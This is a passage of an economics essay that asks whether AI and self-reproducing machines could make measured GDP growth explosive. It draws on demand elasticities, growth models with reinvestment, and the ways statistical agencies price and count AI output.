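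The best evidence would come from price changes for the same model, but these are rare. Zhang and colleagues find that developers of closed models, which outsiders cannot run themselves, change a model's list price in less than 5% of months. The quality-adjusted price falls mainly because better models come onto the market.

Open models are more useful for this purpose because many companies run the same model and compete on price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how each company's token sales respond to day-to-day changes in its prices relative to those of rivals offering the same model. Its preferred estimates of the elasticity are just above one.

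Cheaper AI may not raise total spending, even though a single company's elasticity is slightly above one. When one company cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other companies selling the same model. Suppose a 10% price cut brings in 11% more tokens, of which 8 points come from rivals. If every company cut its price by 10%, nobody would gain from rivals, and total use would rise by only about 3%, giving the whole market an elasticity of 0.3. Demirer and colleagues do not measure how much business comes from rivals. But because a single company's elasticity is so close to one, they think a Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it, is unlikely across the whole market in the short run.

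They also report that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price buyers paid per token stayed fairly constant because customers used the savings to move to better models. This supports the view that spending on machine-made goods can hold up, but through better and newer products rather than a strong response to lower prices.

OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026) describes overall demand for AI as inelastic, with exceptions where very cheap, fast models led people to use AI for many more tasks. It notes that businesses often care little about the price of a model because the bill is tiny compared with the value of the programmer's time it saves. But a company that ignores a bill of a few dollars would probably look for savings if AI came to account for half of its costs.

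Demand also differs between uses. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of programming traffic in about nine weeks as customers move to newer models, but they find no such decline in translation. One plausible reason is that older models already translate well enough for most customers. If so, customers may be close to having all the quality they want in some uses of AI and nowhere near it in others.

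This evidence covers less than three years, and most of it comes from a single marketplace whose customers can switch models unusually easily. Many of those customers are businesses that use AI to produce something else, so their purchases are intermediate inputs and don't directly determine the weights in GDP.

The rise in H100 rental prices that Patel pointed to is another sign of strong demand. As long as demand for computing grows faster than supply, computing will take a growing share of spending. But a higher price alongside a larger quantity means the whole demand curve has shifted, so the rise is weak evidence of how much more computing people would buy if chips became cheap. Patel mentioned the rise in passing and gave no figures, and a temporary chip shortage could also have caused it.

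### Art prints and the relational sector

In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas gave a reason why machine-made goods might make up a smaller share of spending, however good they became. He described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved, and that would therefore stay scarce.

Imas thinks the usual examples of the relational sector, ballerinas and other performers, make it seem too small. A doctor fills out insurance forms, calls drug companies, makes diagnoses and talks to patients. Machines might take over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and offering support. If patients would pay extra for a human to do that part, the doctor's job would belong to the relational sector even though machines did most of the work.

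Imas and colleagues tested whether people value human involvement for its own sake in an experiment where participants spent real money on an art print. Some were told that a person had made it and others that an AI had. When the print was the only copy, people offered much more for the human-made one. Participants who were told there would be 500 copies offered much less for the human-made print than those who thought it was unique, but the number of copies didn't affect offers for the AI-made print.

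In Imas's interpretation, a unique print connects its owner with the artist and copies weaken that connection, whereas people already see AI art as a commodity. This would make human work hard to multiply even with perfect copying machines. A musician could sell a billion recordings but play in only a few people's living rooms.

The experiment is evidence that people will pay more for human work, but not that human work would become a bottleneck. Suppose people always valued one human-made print as much as three AI-made ones. They would pay three times as much for it, but the two kinds of print would still be perfect substitutes. As AI-made prints became almost free, the price of human-made prints would fall with them. Human work would become a bottleneck only if people were unwilling to accept even a very large number of machine-made goods in its place. The experiment did not test this because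 it compared what people would pay for single prints.

Art is also a favorable case for Imas's argument, since buyers of art have always cared who made it. People may feel the same way about a therapist or a teacher, but probably not about whoever prepares their tax return. Imas accepts that the argument fails if people care about human involvement in too few jobs, and presents the relational sector as a scenario to investigate, not a forecast. Imas proposes asking people how much they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and how much for the same service with one task left to a human. Repeating this across many jobs would show how large the sector might be.

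Even then, the answers would come from people who grew up with human doctors and teachers. Children raised with excellent machine tutors might not see the point of paying for a human one. Or they might value human attention more, because its supply would be hard to increase even with more money.

### Tests for an approaching explosion

Besides studying consumers, Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were becoming good enough substitutes for labor in production. If consumers switch easily to fast-growing goods, overall growth can rise only to the growth rate of those goods, but if producers can substitute machines for people easily enough, the machines help make more machines and growth can keep accelerating. In a simulation by Nordhaus with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between machines and labor, and machines improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

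Nordhaus proposed six tests. Two were weakly positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. Three were negative, because productivity growth was not accelerating, capital per unit of output was not rising rapidly, and mismeasurement did not seem to be hiding a boom. The remaining test, whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was above one, was ambiguous. Nordhaus put the elasticity close to one, but Jones and Tonetti cite a preferred estimate of 0.3 from a later review of many studies.

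Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and estimated that growth would take about a century to reach 20% a year. Straight-line extension is not a safe way to forecast an explosion, because capital's share can rise very quickly when machines can fully replace workers. In the earlier example of an economy with both kinds of producer, machines went from 1% of output to half of it in about 14 years.

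Trammell and colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now maintain *Tracking the economic singularity*, an updated set of 12 tests for an approaching transformation. The July 1, 2026 version rates two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private business assets. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use looks normal. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

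The ratings compare recent data with what we would expect if each indicator had fluctuated around its 2010 level. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it lands in the top 20% of simulated outcomes. Six of the 12 indicators do, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But several of the indicators overlap, and the two strongest continue upward trends that began well before modern AI. Even so, the result is a little more suggestive than Trammell's earlier report to Epoch AI that the indicators were all as flat as ever.

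The tracker leaves out the elasticity between capital and labor because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It does include the network-adjusted capital share, a measure that is closer to self-reproduction. This is the fraction of spending on a good that ends up with the owners of capital once you follow every payment down the supply chain.

Suppose an electronics company pays 30 cents of each dollar of revenue to its owners, 20 cents to its workers and 50 cents to suppliers. If the suppliers divide their revenue the same way, their owners get another 15 cents, the owners of the suppliers' suppliers get 7.5 cents, and so on. Owners across the whole supply chain receive 60 cents in total, so the network-adjusted capital share is 60%. Economists calculate actual shares from the same kind of input-output tables that Binder used to estimate how fast industry could copy itself.

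A good made with no human labor anywhere in its supply chain would have a network-adjusted capital share of 100%, ignoring taxes. Trammell estimates that the share for US computers and electronics is around 50% and has changed little over time. In the Stanford tracker, the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

Even in electronics, about half of what buyers pay ends up as payment for labor. If the services of all the machines in the supply chain became free and production methods stayed the same, electronics would get only about 50% cheaper. This is strong evidence that self-reproducing capital does not exist yet, at least in the United States. Trammell concedes that looking only at US figures could miss more automated industries elsewhere, such as in Japan.

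None of these tests gives much warning. Trammell compares Nordhaus's method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. The network-adjusted share should give more warning, because chip production might become fully automated before most other industries. But even if that share approached 100%, GDP would still depend on how people spent their money.

### Far outside the data

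The main problem with all these estimates is that they come from economies of roughly today's size. The histories of cloth and steel suggest that elasticities can fall a lot as goods become abundant.

Suppose machine-made goods start at 10% of spending with an elasticity of 1.5, and the elasticity falls by 0.1 each time their quantity doubles relative to everything else. Their share of spending would rise to about 19% after five doublings, then fall to 8% after ten and 1.5% after twelve. By then, their quantity relative to everything else would be about 4,000 times its starting level. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5, their share would be 64% after twelve doublings.

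An economist who saw only the first two doublings would have estimated an elasticity of about 1.4 or 1.5, seen the spending share rise, and had little reason to doubt that it would keep rising. Economists could also make the opposite mistake. Demand for today's machine-made goods might look inelastic because people have enough of them, but an automated economy might later produce goods that people want far more of.

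## Whether reinvestment keeps robots and compute a large part of GDP

Even if households stopped buying more of what machines make, businesses might keep buying machines. These count in GDP as investment, so they could raise measured growth even if consumption barely moved. Suppose that new machines take 20% of all spending, that their output doubles every year, and that everything else grows by 1%. GDP growth is then

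(0.20 × 100%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 20.8%

With an investment share of a little over 29%, growth would reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

Self-reproducing machines could keep doubling until they ran short of resources. Their 20% share of spending is less certain, because it is measured at current prices and would shrink if robot prices fell faster than the number of robots grew.

AI's share of investment is currently rising. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter summary of research on AI companies' investment, the five companies with the largest data centers spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The researchers estimate that this will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of US private fixed investment. But this spending is weak evidence of what would happen to the investment share if machines became almost free, because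 the computers these companies are buying are still expensive and work alongside people.

### Why new machines count

Durán and Licandro (2022) argue in *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?* that it makes sense to count robots that only build more robots (NIPA stands for the US national accounts). People who buy a machine give up consumption today to have more later, so the price they pay reflects what the later consumption is worth to them. Suppose a breakthrough makes new machines much more productive, and people consume less for a while to buy them. They are better off even though their consumption has fallen, and GDP can rise because it includes the new machines.

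In a numerical example from Durán and Licandro, consumption grows by 2% a year, investment grows by 6%, and investment makes up 20% of spending, so GDP grows by 2.8%. They compare this with an economy where the same consumer goods appear without any investment. People there consume just as much and are just as well off, but GDP grows by only 2%. Investment can therefore add to measured growth without changing what people consume. With robots, it could add much more than 0.8 percentage points.

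### A model with two uses for machines

Rebelo's (1990) model in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* was built to explain why some countries grow faster than others, but it also fits self-reproducing machines well. Some machines make more machines with no other input. The rest are combined with an input that can't be accumulated to make consumer goods. Rebelo's example of that input is land, but a fixed supply of human labor would play the same role. Growth can continue forever because the economy has what Rebelo calls a "core" of capital goods, which are produced without using that input directly or indirectly.

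In a competitive market, a machine has to earn the same in both uses, or its owner would move it. Machines that make machines earn all the revenue from selling them, since they have no workers or landlords to share it with. Machines that make consumer goods earn only a fraction t of the revenue, and workers get the rest. If each machine earns the same amount, then

investment spending ÷ consumption spending = t × M

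Here M is the number of machines making machines for each machine making consumer goods. The price of a machine does not appear in the formula, so investment keeps its share of GDP however cheap machines become, as long as t and M stay constant.

If, as in the opening example, consumption grows by only 1% while the number of machines doubles, and machines are the only source of growth, then t can be only about 1%. An investment share of 20% would then require M = 25, so 96% of all machines would be making other machines. This is possible, but only if people wanted to use that many machines to make more machines.

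Durán and Licandro solve the same model for measured growth. Leaving aside machines that wear out, their formulas imply that

GDP growth = A × investment share

where A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. This looks like the sA rule from the model with a single good, but there s was the fraction of machines, or of output, that went into making more machines. Here it is a fraction of spending. Half of the machines could be busy making machines while investment accounted for only 1% of GDP, and measured growth would then be 1% of A.

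Durán and Licandro point out that replacing worn-out machines adds to GDP but not to people's wellbeing, so net output is the better guide to welfare. Wear and tear matters less when the stock of machines grows quickly, because replacements are then a smaller share of investment. If 10% of machines wear out each year, replacements make up five-sixths of investment when the stock grows by 2% a year, but only one-sixth when it grows by 50%.

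### When machines keep their share of income

Suppose that machines always earn a third of the revenue from consumer goods, and that half of all machines make machines. Then t is 1/3 and M is 1, so investment spending is a third of consumption spending, or 25% of GDP. If each machine can build one machine a year, the stock grows by 50% a year with continuous compounding, which all growth rates in this model use. Consumption grows a third as fast, at about 17%, because the extra machines have to work with the same number of people. GDP growth is

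(0.25 × 50%) + (0.75 × 17%) = 25%

That comes to about 28% over a full year, just short of explosive growth.

Machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods at a rate of about 33% a year, which exactly offsets the faster growth in their number. The investment share and GDP growth therefore both stay at 25%. If owners put 80% of the machines to work making machines, both would be 57%.

All this requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in making consumer goods to be exactly one. Rebelo assumes this because steady growth is impossible without it, not because of evidence that it holds for very large numbers of machines.

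### When extra machines add little to consumption

Suppose instead that machines and people are poor substitutes in making consumer goods. A concert, for example, still needs musicians even if robots carry the instruments. Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity of substitution between tasks in production well below one. With a value of 0.5, each doubling of the machines that make consumer goods halves those machines' total earnings relative to workers' earnings. In the table, the starting position is the same as before, and half of the machines always make machines.

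| Doublings of the machine stock | Years passed | Machines' share of consumer-goods revenue (t) | Investment share of GDP | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13.9 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The number of machines grows by 50% a year in every row. Consumption growth starts at 17% and falls to 10% after one doubling and to 5.6% after two. GDP growth goes through the same values one doubling later, so counting investment delays the slowdown by about 17 months in this example. It also raises the ceiling somewhat, from 1.5 times the starting level for consumption to twice the starting level for measured GDP. If workers also became 1% more productive each year, growth would settle near 1% instead of zero.

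Owners could keep the investment share up by moving more machines into making machines, which would raise M as t fell. But people who invest in order to consume later would have little reason to do this. Once consumption has almost stopped growing, they keep investing only if the return, measured in consumer goods, at least matches their impatience. Suppose their impatience is 2% a year. Machines still yield 100% a year in machines, so a 2% return in consumer goods means that the price of machines is falling at a rate of 98% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls twice as fast as the number of machines making consumer goods rises, so that number must be growing by 49% a year. Growth at that rate requires about half of all machines to be making machines, so M stays close to one and the investment share falls toward zero.

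### High returns in robots, low returns in consumption

Trammell made a similar point when Patel argued that explosive growth would have to bring high returns on investment. If every robot could become 100 within a year, Trammell said, the interest rate would be 10,000% in units of robots. But the price of a robot could fall so fast that the investor could buy few more consumer goods than before.

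If one robot becomes 100 over a year and the price of robots falls by 90%, the 100 are worth what ten were worth at the start, so the investor's money has grown tenfold. If the price falls by 99%, the 100 robots are worth no more consumer goods than the original one was, and the return is zero. In Rebelo's model, the return in consumer goods is the return in machines minus the rate at which machines get cheaper. If a third of the revenue from consumer goods goes to machines, the return is 100% − 33% = 67% a year, which is still very high. If extra machines add little to consumption, the return falls until it roughly matches people's impatience.

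Trammell complained that too many economic models rule this out by assuming a single good, "this chimera of a thing called output", that people can either consume or invest. Robots can't get cheaper relative to consumption in these models because both are the same good. The replication model, which Trammell uses in his own essay, has the same weakness.

### What happened when equipment got cheaper

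So far, the United States has looked more like the economy where machines keep their share. *Balanced Growth Revisited* (Whelan, 2000) studied durable goods, which include business equipment as well as cars and appliances. Their price has fallen relative to other goods since the late 1950s, but their share of business output at current prices showed no trend over 50 years. The ratio of investment spending to consumption spending showed no trend either.

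Because the share held steady, durable goods kept adding to measured growth. Between 1957 and 1999, output of durable goods per hour worked grew 3.9% a year, output of everything else 1.8%, and the chain-weighted average was 2.3%. Whelan attributes 58% of that average to better methods of making durable goods, even though they made up only about a fifth of output. More than a third of this contribution came indirectly, because cheaper equipment raised output in the rest of the economy.

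Whelan's figures also show how much fixed prices would have exaggerated the boom in equipment. Valued at 1992 prices, US investment grew by 22.5% in 1998 and GDP by 6.6%, compared with 11.4% and 3.9% with chain-weighting.

The stable share is weaker evidence for the future than it looks, because output of durable goods rose only about 2.4-fold relative to everything else over those 42 years. In the economy with a constant 25% investment share, machines would outgrow consumption by that much in less than three years. The data also can't rule out an elasticity below one. With an elasticity of 0.85, a thousandfold rise in relative quantity would lower relative spending by 70%, but a 2.4-fold rise would have lowered it by just 14%, which would be easy to miss among business-cycle fluctuations.

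Falling machine prices also make the choice of growth measure more important. Some economists value investment by the quantity of consumer goods that the same money would buy, so getting more machines for the same money does not raise measured investment. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf (2017), in *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, find that US GDP per worker grew by 1.33% a year between 1947 and 2018 by this measure and by 1.68% with chain-weighting. Over 70 years, that difference makes chain-weighted GDP per worker about 27% higher.

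In a robot economy, growth could be explosive when chain-weighted but not when measured in consumer goods. If the number of machines grew by 60% a year, their owners received a third of the revenue from consumer goods, and investment was 25% of GDP, growth would be 30% by the first measure and 20% by the second. Valentinyi and colleagues prefer chain-weighting because it remains a reasonable guide to welfare when relative prices change at an uneven pace. Official US statistics also use it, so a forecast of the published figure should include the full growth in the number of machines.

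### Owners who always want more machines

If some people wanted machines for reasons other than consumption, investment could keep its share of GDP even when machines were nearly useless for consumption. Suppose such people keep investment at 25% of GDP in the economy where extra machines add little to consumption. If each machine can build one machine a year, measured growth stays at 25% forever, though consumption never exceeds 1.5 times its starting level. By the time the stock of machines has doubled ten times, about 97% of them are making other machines. Everyone else loses very little, since moving all those machines into consumer goods would raise consumption by only about 1%.

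In this situation, the growth rate depends heavily on how GDP is defined. Trammell's essay defines real GDP, for theoretical purposes, as what real consumption would be if people saved nothing. By that definition, GDP would have almost stopped growing, but a statistical agency using chain-weighting would report growth of 25%.

There may already be people with preferences like these. Trammell and Jones suggest that an extra dollar of spending may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. But very rich people usually keep investing. In the interview, Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but prefers that it build more data centers. Patel also mentioned Elon Musk's plans for machines on the Moon that would launch cargo into space.

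Trammell argued that a few such people could be enough. Someone who wants to explore the universe will save more than someone who has all the machines they want. In the long run, the person who saves more holds most of the wealth, so their purchases largely determine what the economy makes.

Other motives could have the same effect. Trammell suggested that people might compete for political, religious or philosophical influence, with each side spending more because the other does. Countries could compete in the same way by building military robots. Suppose two rivals start with equal numbers of robots that can each build one robot a year, and one country reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has 2.7 times as many robots as the second. Trammell also mentioned philanthropists who believe that creating more happy beings makes the world better. They could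 use almost unlimited wealth, for example by capturing the energy of stars to run simulations of happy minds.

Measured growth of this kind need not make anyone better off. Durán and Licandro consider a government that subsidizes the production of machines beyond what people would choose. GDP then grows faster, but people initially give up consumption they would have preferred to keep, and the national accounts generally miss that loss. An arms race could have a similar result, since each country's new robots might only cancel out the other's.

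The usual reply is that great fortunes don't last. Imas pointed out that rich industrialists of the past built libraries, and argued that people mostly accumulate wealth to win admiration, not for its own sake. Those industrialists also died, and Trammell accepted that heirs who squandered their inheritance and foundations that spent it had kept accumulators from taking over the economy. Patel added that before index funds, heirs had no easy way to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy, and suggested that the Rockefellers would be trillionaires by now if they had managed it.

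Death and careless heirs would be much less of an obstacle if machines multiplied quickly. Suppose a group of accumulators starts with 1% of all machines. If their holdings grow two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they need about 230 years to own half, long enough for many generations of heirs to lose the money. If they reinvest everything and their machines grow by 100% a year while other people's grow by 50%, they need about nine years. Patel also thought people might live much longer, or set up trusts that kept reinvesting after their deaths.

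Imas's other reply is stronger. He argued that if people have all the capital they want, the return on accumulating more will be low, and the rich will consume more instead. How much this matters depends on how useful machines remain for producing consumer goods. If a third of the revenue from consumer goods still goes to machines, the return measured in consumer goods is 67% a year, and people who keep accumulating capital could become very rich.

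If extra machines add little to consumption, an accumulator who reinvested everything would double their robots every eight months, but the robots' total value, measured in consumer goods, would eventually rise by only about 2% a year. Wealth would lie mainly in what stayed scarce, such as land and people's work, so owning most of the robots would not mean owning most of the wealth. Accumulators could keep the investment share high in that economy only if they also received a large part of the income from scarce things and spent it on robots. For example, a landlord who put all the rent from beach houses into robots would spend the same amount on them however cheap they became.

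Governments could also limit accumulation. In Rebelo's model, a permanent tax on investment permanently lowers the growth rate because it reduces the reward for building machines. A permanent tax on consumption leaves growth unchanged. A country that replaced its income tax with a consumption tax would therefore encourage growth from machines making machines.

AIs might become the main accumulators of capital. Patel argued that companies and AI agents that reinvested everything in growth would eventually outnumber those that stopped to consume, whatever their original goals. Imas saw no reason to expect that an AI with a welfare of its own would want services from humans. The extreme case of reinvestment is a von Neumann probe, a machine that travels to another star, builds copies of itself there and sends them on to further stars.

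Such probes could fill the galaxy without appearing in GDP. Trammell noted that GDP includes only final consumption and investment goods, so it is unclear how a probe that copied itself would count. If statisticians recognized the probe as a person that owned itself, they could treat each copy as something it bought instead of, say, a ballet performance. If they did not, and nobody else owned the probe, GDP would exclude its copies, just as it excludes the offspring of wild animals.

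## What the statistical agencies would record

Statisticians already have to decide how to count robots, data centers and AI services. Growth models assume something close to an ideal index, in which every good enters as soon as someone buys it, its price is adjusted for quality, and the spending weights are always up to date. Published GDP only approximates such an index. Agencies must decide which purchases are final, find a price index for each, and revise their estimates as late surveys come in. If the quantities of some goods multiplied every year, these choices could change measured growth by several percentage points.

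### Which machines and services count

Most countries follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook for measuring GDP. Under its rules, a robot, server or data center counts as fixed investment because a business uses it in production for more than a year.

The rule also covers assets that a firm makes for itself. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of BEA, gives the example of a telephone company that builds its own AI customer-service software. The research is worth $50 and the finished software another $50. The company sells neither, but BEA records $100 of investment. US businesses made $97 billion of software for their own use in 2024, according to *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

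A company that kept all its robots and set them to build more would still add to GDP, but statisticians would struggle to measure how much. Without a sale there is no price, so they would have to use the price of a similar robot or add up the costs of making one. A robot built by other robots would have no wage cost, and most of its cost would be wear on the machines that built it and the return their owner could have earned by using them for something else. Statisticians would have to estimate that return, and if no robot company sold its robots, a large part of GDP could depend on the estimate.

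AI services that businesses buy are usually intermediate inputs. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a finished program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the designer $75.

AI of this kind raises real GDP only through what its business customers produce. If it let the designer write two programs for the $100 that one used to cost, real output would double, but BEA would record the doubling only if its price index for software fell by half. The price index for the AI service itself hardly affects total GDP, because a steeper fall in it would raise the AI company's real output and the designer's real inputs by the same amount.

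The price of AI matters more to measured GDP when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreigner, because those sales count as final demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports growing exports of AI-related services, although the data also include other digital services.

Gross output, which includes businesses' sales to one another, can grow much faster than GDP. In the second quarter of 2026, after inflation, gross output grew at an annual rate of 5.0% and GDP at 2.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The figures do not show how much of that gap was due to AI.

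Training a model is harder to classify. A company that trains a model and sells access to it for a year or two owns something much like a machine. BEA counts research and software as investment, so GDP should already include much of the cost of developing models under those categories. BEA's most detailed tables have no category for AI, and the OECD notes that there is still no standard definition of AI investment as a separate kind of asset.

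The 2025 revision of the SNA expanded investment to include data that firms collect for their own use. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper by Santiago Calderón, finds that this change would have raised average annual US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points. A similar change for AI models could matter more if companies spent a large part of GDP on training.

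GDP also includes spending to replace old machines, which rises when machines become obsolete faster. Suppose a company wants to keep $100 billion worth of servers. If servers last five years, it has to buy $20 billion of them a year. If better chips make them obsolete after two years, it has to buy $50 billion a year. GDP includes the extra $30 billion a year even though the company's servers are worth no more than before. Net domestic product excludes it because it subtracts depreciation.

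### Better products at the same price

Price indexes usually track the price of the same item from month to month, which is called the matched-model method. Suppose an AI model costs $10 per million tokens, and a rival that is twice as useful comes out at the same price. A matched-model index stays flat because neither company has changed its price, even though buyers can now get twice as much for their money.

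Hedonic adjustment tries to correct this. Statisticians estimate how prices vary with characteristics such as a computer's speed and memory, then calculate how the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed. The blog post *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that the price of a computer in the US consumer price index fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Shoppers did not pay three-quarters less, because they were buying better computers, and few would still have wanted the 2005 version.

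*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) applies both methods to AI services, using about 21,000 listed prices and a measure of capability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. Half of the hedonic decline came in two months, when companies released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini while the prices of models already on sale barely moved.

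The 40% figure has a wide 95% interval, from about 10% to 59%. Zhu also finds no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, though the data on tasks are much thinner. Still, the comparison shows why the choice of method matters for official statistics. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US consumer price index, uses matched models for software without hedonic adjustment.

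Measured software prices have risen recently. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), suggests that new AI features may be part of the reason. If a company adds an AI assistant to its word processor and charges 10% more, an agency that doesn't adjust for the assistant will record the increase as inflation instead of extra output.

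Entirely new goods are even harder to measure, because they have no earlier price for comparison. Agencies may also be slow to include them. The economist Jerry Hausman found that leaving out cell phone service made the official US price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast. Agencies may never count free services, so if someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a tutor, measured consumption falls.

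These errors could hide explosive growth. Suppose machine-made goods take 20% of spending, their output doubles every year while their prices halve, and output of everything else grows by 1%. GDP growth, weighted by spending shares at the start of the year, should be about 21%. If the agency recorded a price fall of only 29%, it would calculate that output of machine-made goods had risen by 41% and would publish GDP growth of about 9%.

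### A 24-fold rise in AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate what the US figures would look like with a much more aggressive quality adjustment. They calculate how many hours AI chips run from the electricity that AI data centers use, the mix of chips and the power each type draws, then value those hours at rental prices. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing roughly tripled each year, faster than spending, because newer chips did more computing per dollar.

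Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of the computing goes to running models for users (inference) and half to research and training. For inference, they track the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, but models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimate that the effective price fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much inference as a year earlier. Spending also rose 2.4-fold, so quality-adjusted inference output rose about 39-fold.

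For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Together with the growth in computing, this implies training output rose nearly ninefold. Combining the two, they find quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or about 24-fold each year.

They also calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centers and AI laboratories are on an island that imports its labor and electricity. In 2025 the island's GDP was about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices it was $31.2 trillion, more than the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the larger figure doesn't mean that AI was larger than the rest of the economy.

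Some of the inputs are guesses. The equal split between training and inference comes from anecdotal reports, and the method assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if they somewhat overstated the improvement in quality. That seems right, since the amount of computing alone tripled.

Their more important caveat is that higher benchmark scores may not be worth much to users. Conversable Economist also says that extra speed and power may add little beyond a certain level. When customers pay full price for the newest model, even though they could get last year's performance for a small fraction of that price, this shows that they value the improvement, but not that it is worth 16 times as much to them.

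Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and computer chips was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth, and they don't claim that errors in measuring AI change headline growth much today. They expect AI to be different if it becomes a substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with last year's AI, so its price might stop falling so fast, and growth in AI output would add more directly to GDP. This is possible, but it is a prediction about demand, so a better price index could not confirm it in advance.

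### Seven percentage points or 0.7

If all this AI output had been final output and BEA had used Korinek and McKelvey's growth rate, the effect on GDP would also have depended on the size of the economy. Angry Bear's *Economic Numbers Portraying the United States Economy* (2026) puts US GDP at $30.8 trillion in 2025. TrendForce's *United States* (2026) gives growth of 5.1% before adjusting for inflation, which implies GDP of about $29.3 trillion in 2024. AI spending was therefore 0.31% of GDP in 2024 and 0.71% in 2025.

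At 2024 prices, AI would have added

0.31% × 22.7 = 7.0 percentage points

to growth in 2025. At 2025 prices, the $90 billion of AI output from 2024 would have cost only about $9 billion. The increase to $219 billion is then worth $210 billion, which adds only about 0.7 points. The Fisher formula, which averages the two indexes, gives 3.8 points if everything else grew by 2.1%. This is close to the four points that Korinek and McKelvey give as an upper bound for 2025. Their upper bound for 2024 is two points.

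The result depends just as much on the price index. The table repeats the calculation with Zhu's two estimates, applied to all AI output for simplicity. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for inference and training together imply that prices fell about 90%.

| Assumed fall in AI prices in 2025 | Rise in AI output | Added to growth at 2024 prices | Added at 2025 prices | Added with the Fisher formula |
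|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Zhu, matched models) | 2.6-fold | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 40% (Zhu, hedonic) | 4-fold | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 90% (Korinek and McKelvey) | 24-fold | 7.0 points | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |

Even the Fisher formula is unreliable when prices change this much within a year. If AI's price, quantity and share of spending had changed smoothly, and statisticians had updated the weights continuously, the gain in the last row would have been about 1.6 points instead of 3.8. Annual chain-weighting could therefore overstate growth during an explosion, while delays in adjusting for quality could understate it.

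Most of the 3.8 points would not belong in GDP, because businesses buy much of this AI as an intermediate input. If only the training half, which rises only ninefold, counted as final output, it would add about 0.8 points under the Fisher formula. BEA's estimate would probably be even lower, because the agency does not adjust the output of AI research for quality in this way.

### What the official figures show now

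US growth has recently been fast, but nowhere near explosive. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A separate estimate that adds up incomes instead of spending gave 4.4%. Quarterly figures are volatile, and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. In March, BEA (2026) estimated growth of 2.1% for 2025 as a whole.

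Investment in computing is growing much faster than the rest of the economy. In the third quarter, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment, 9.6% in software and 7.5% in research and development, according to BEA's first estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). US businesses spent $1.38 trillion on information processing equipment and software in 2025, about 4.5% of GDP and 16% more than in 2024, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. Much of this spending has nothing to do with AI.

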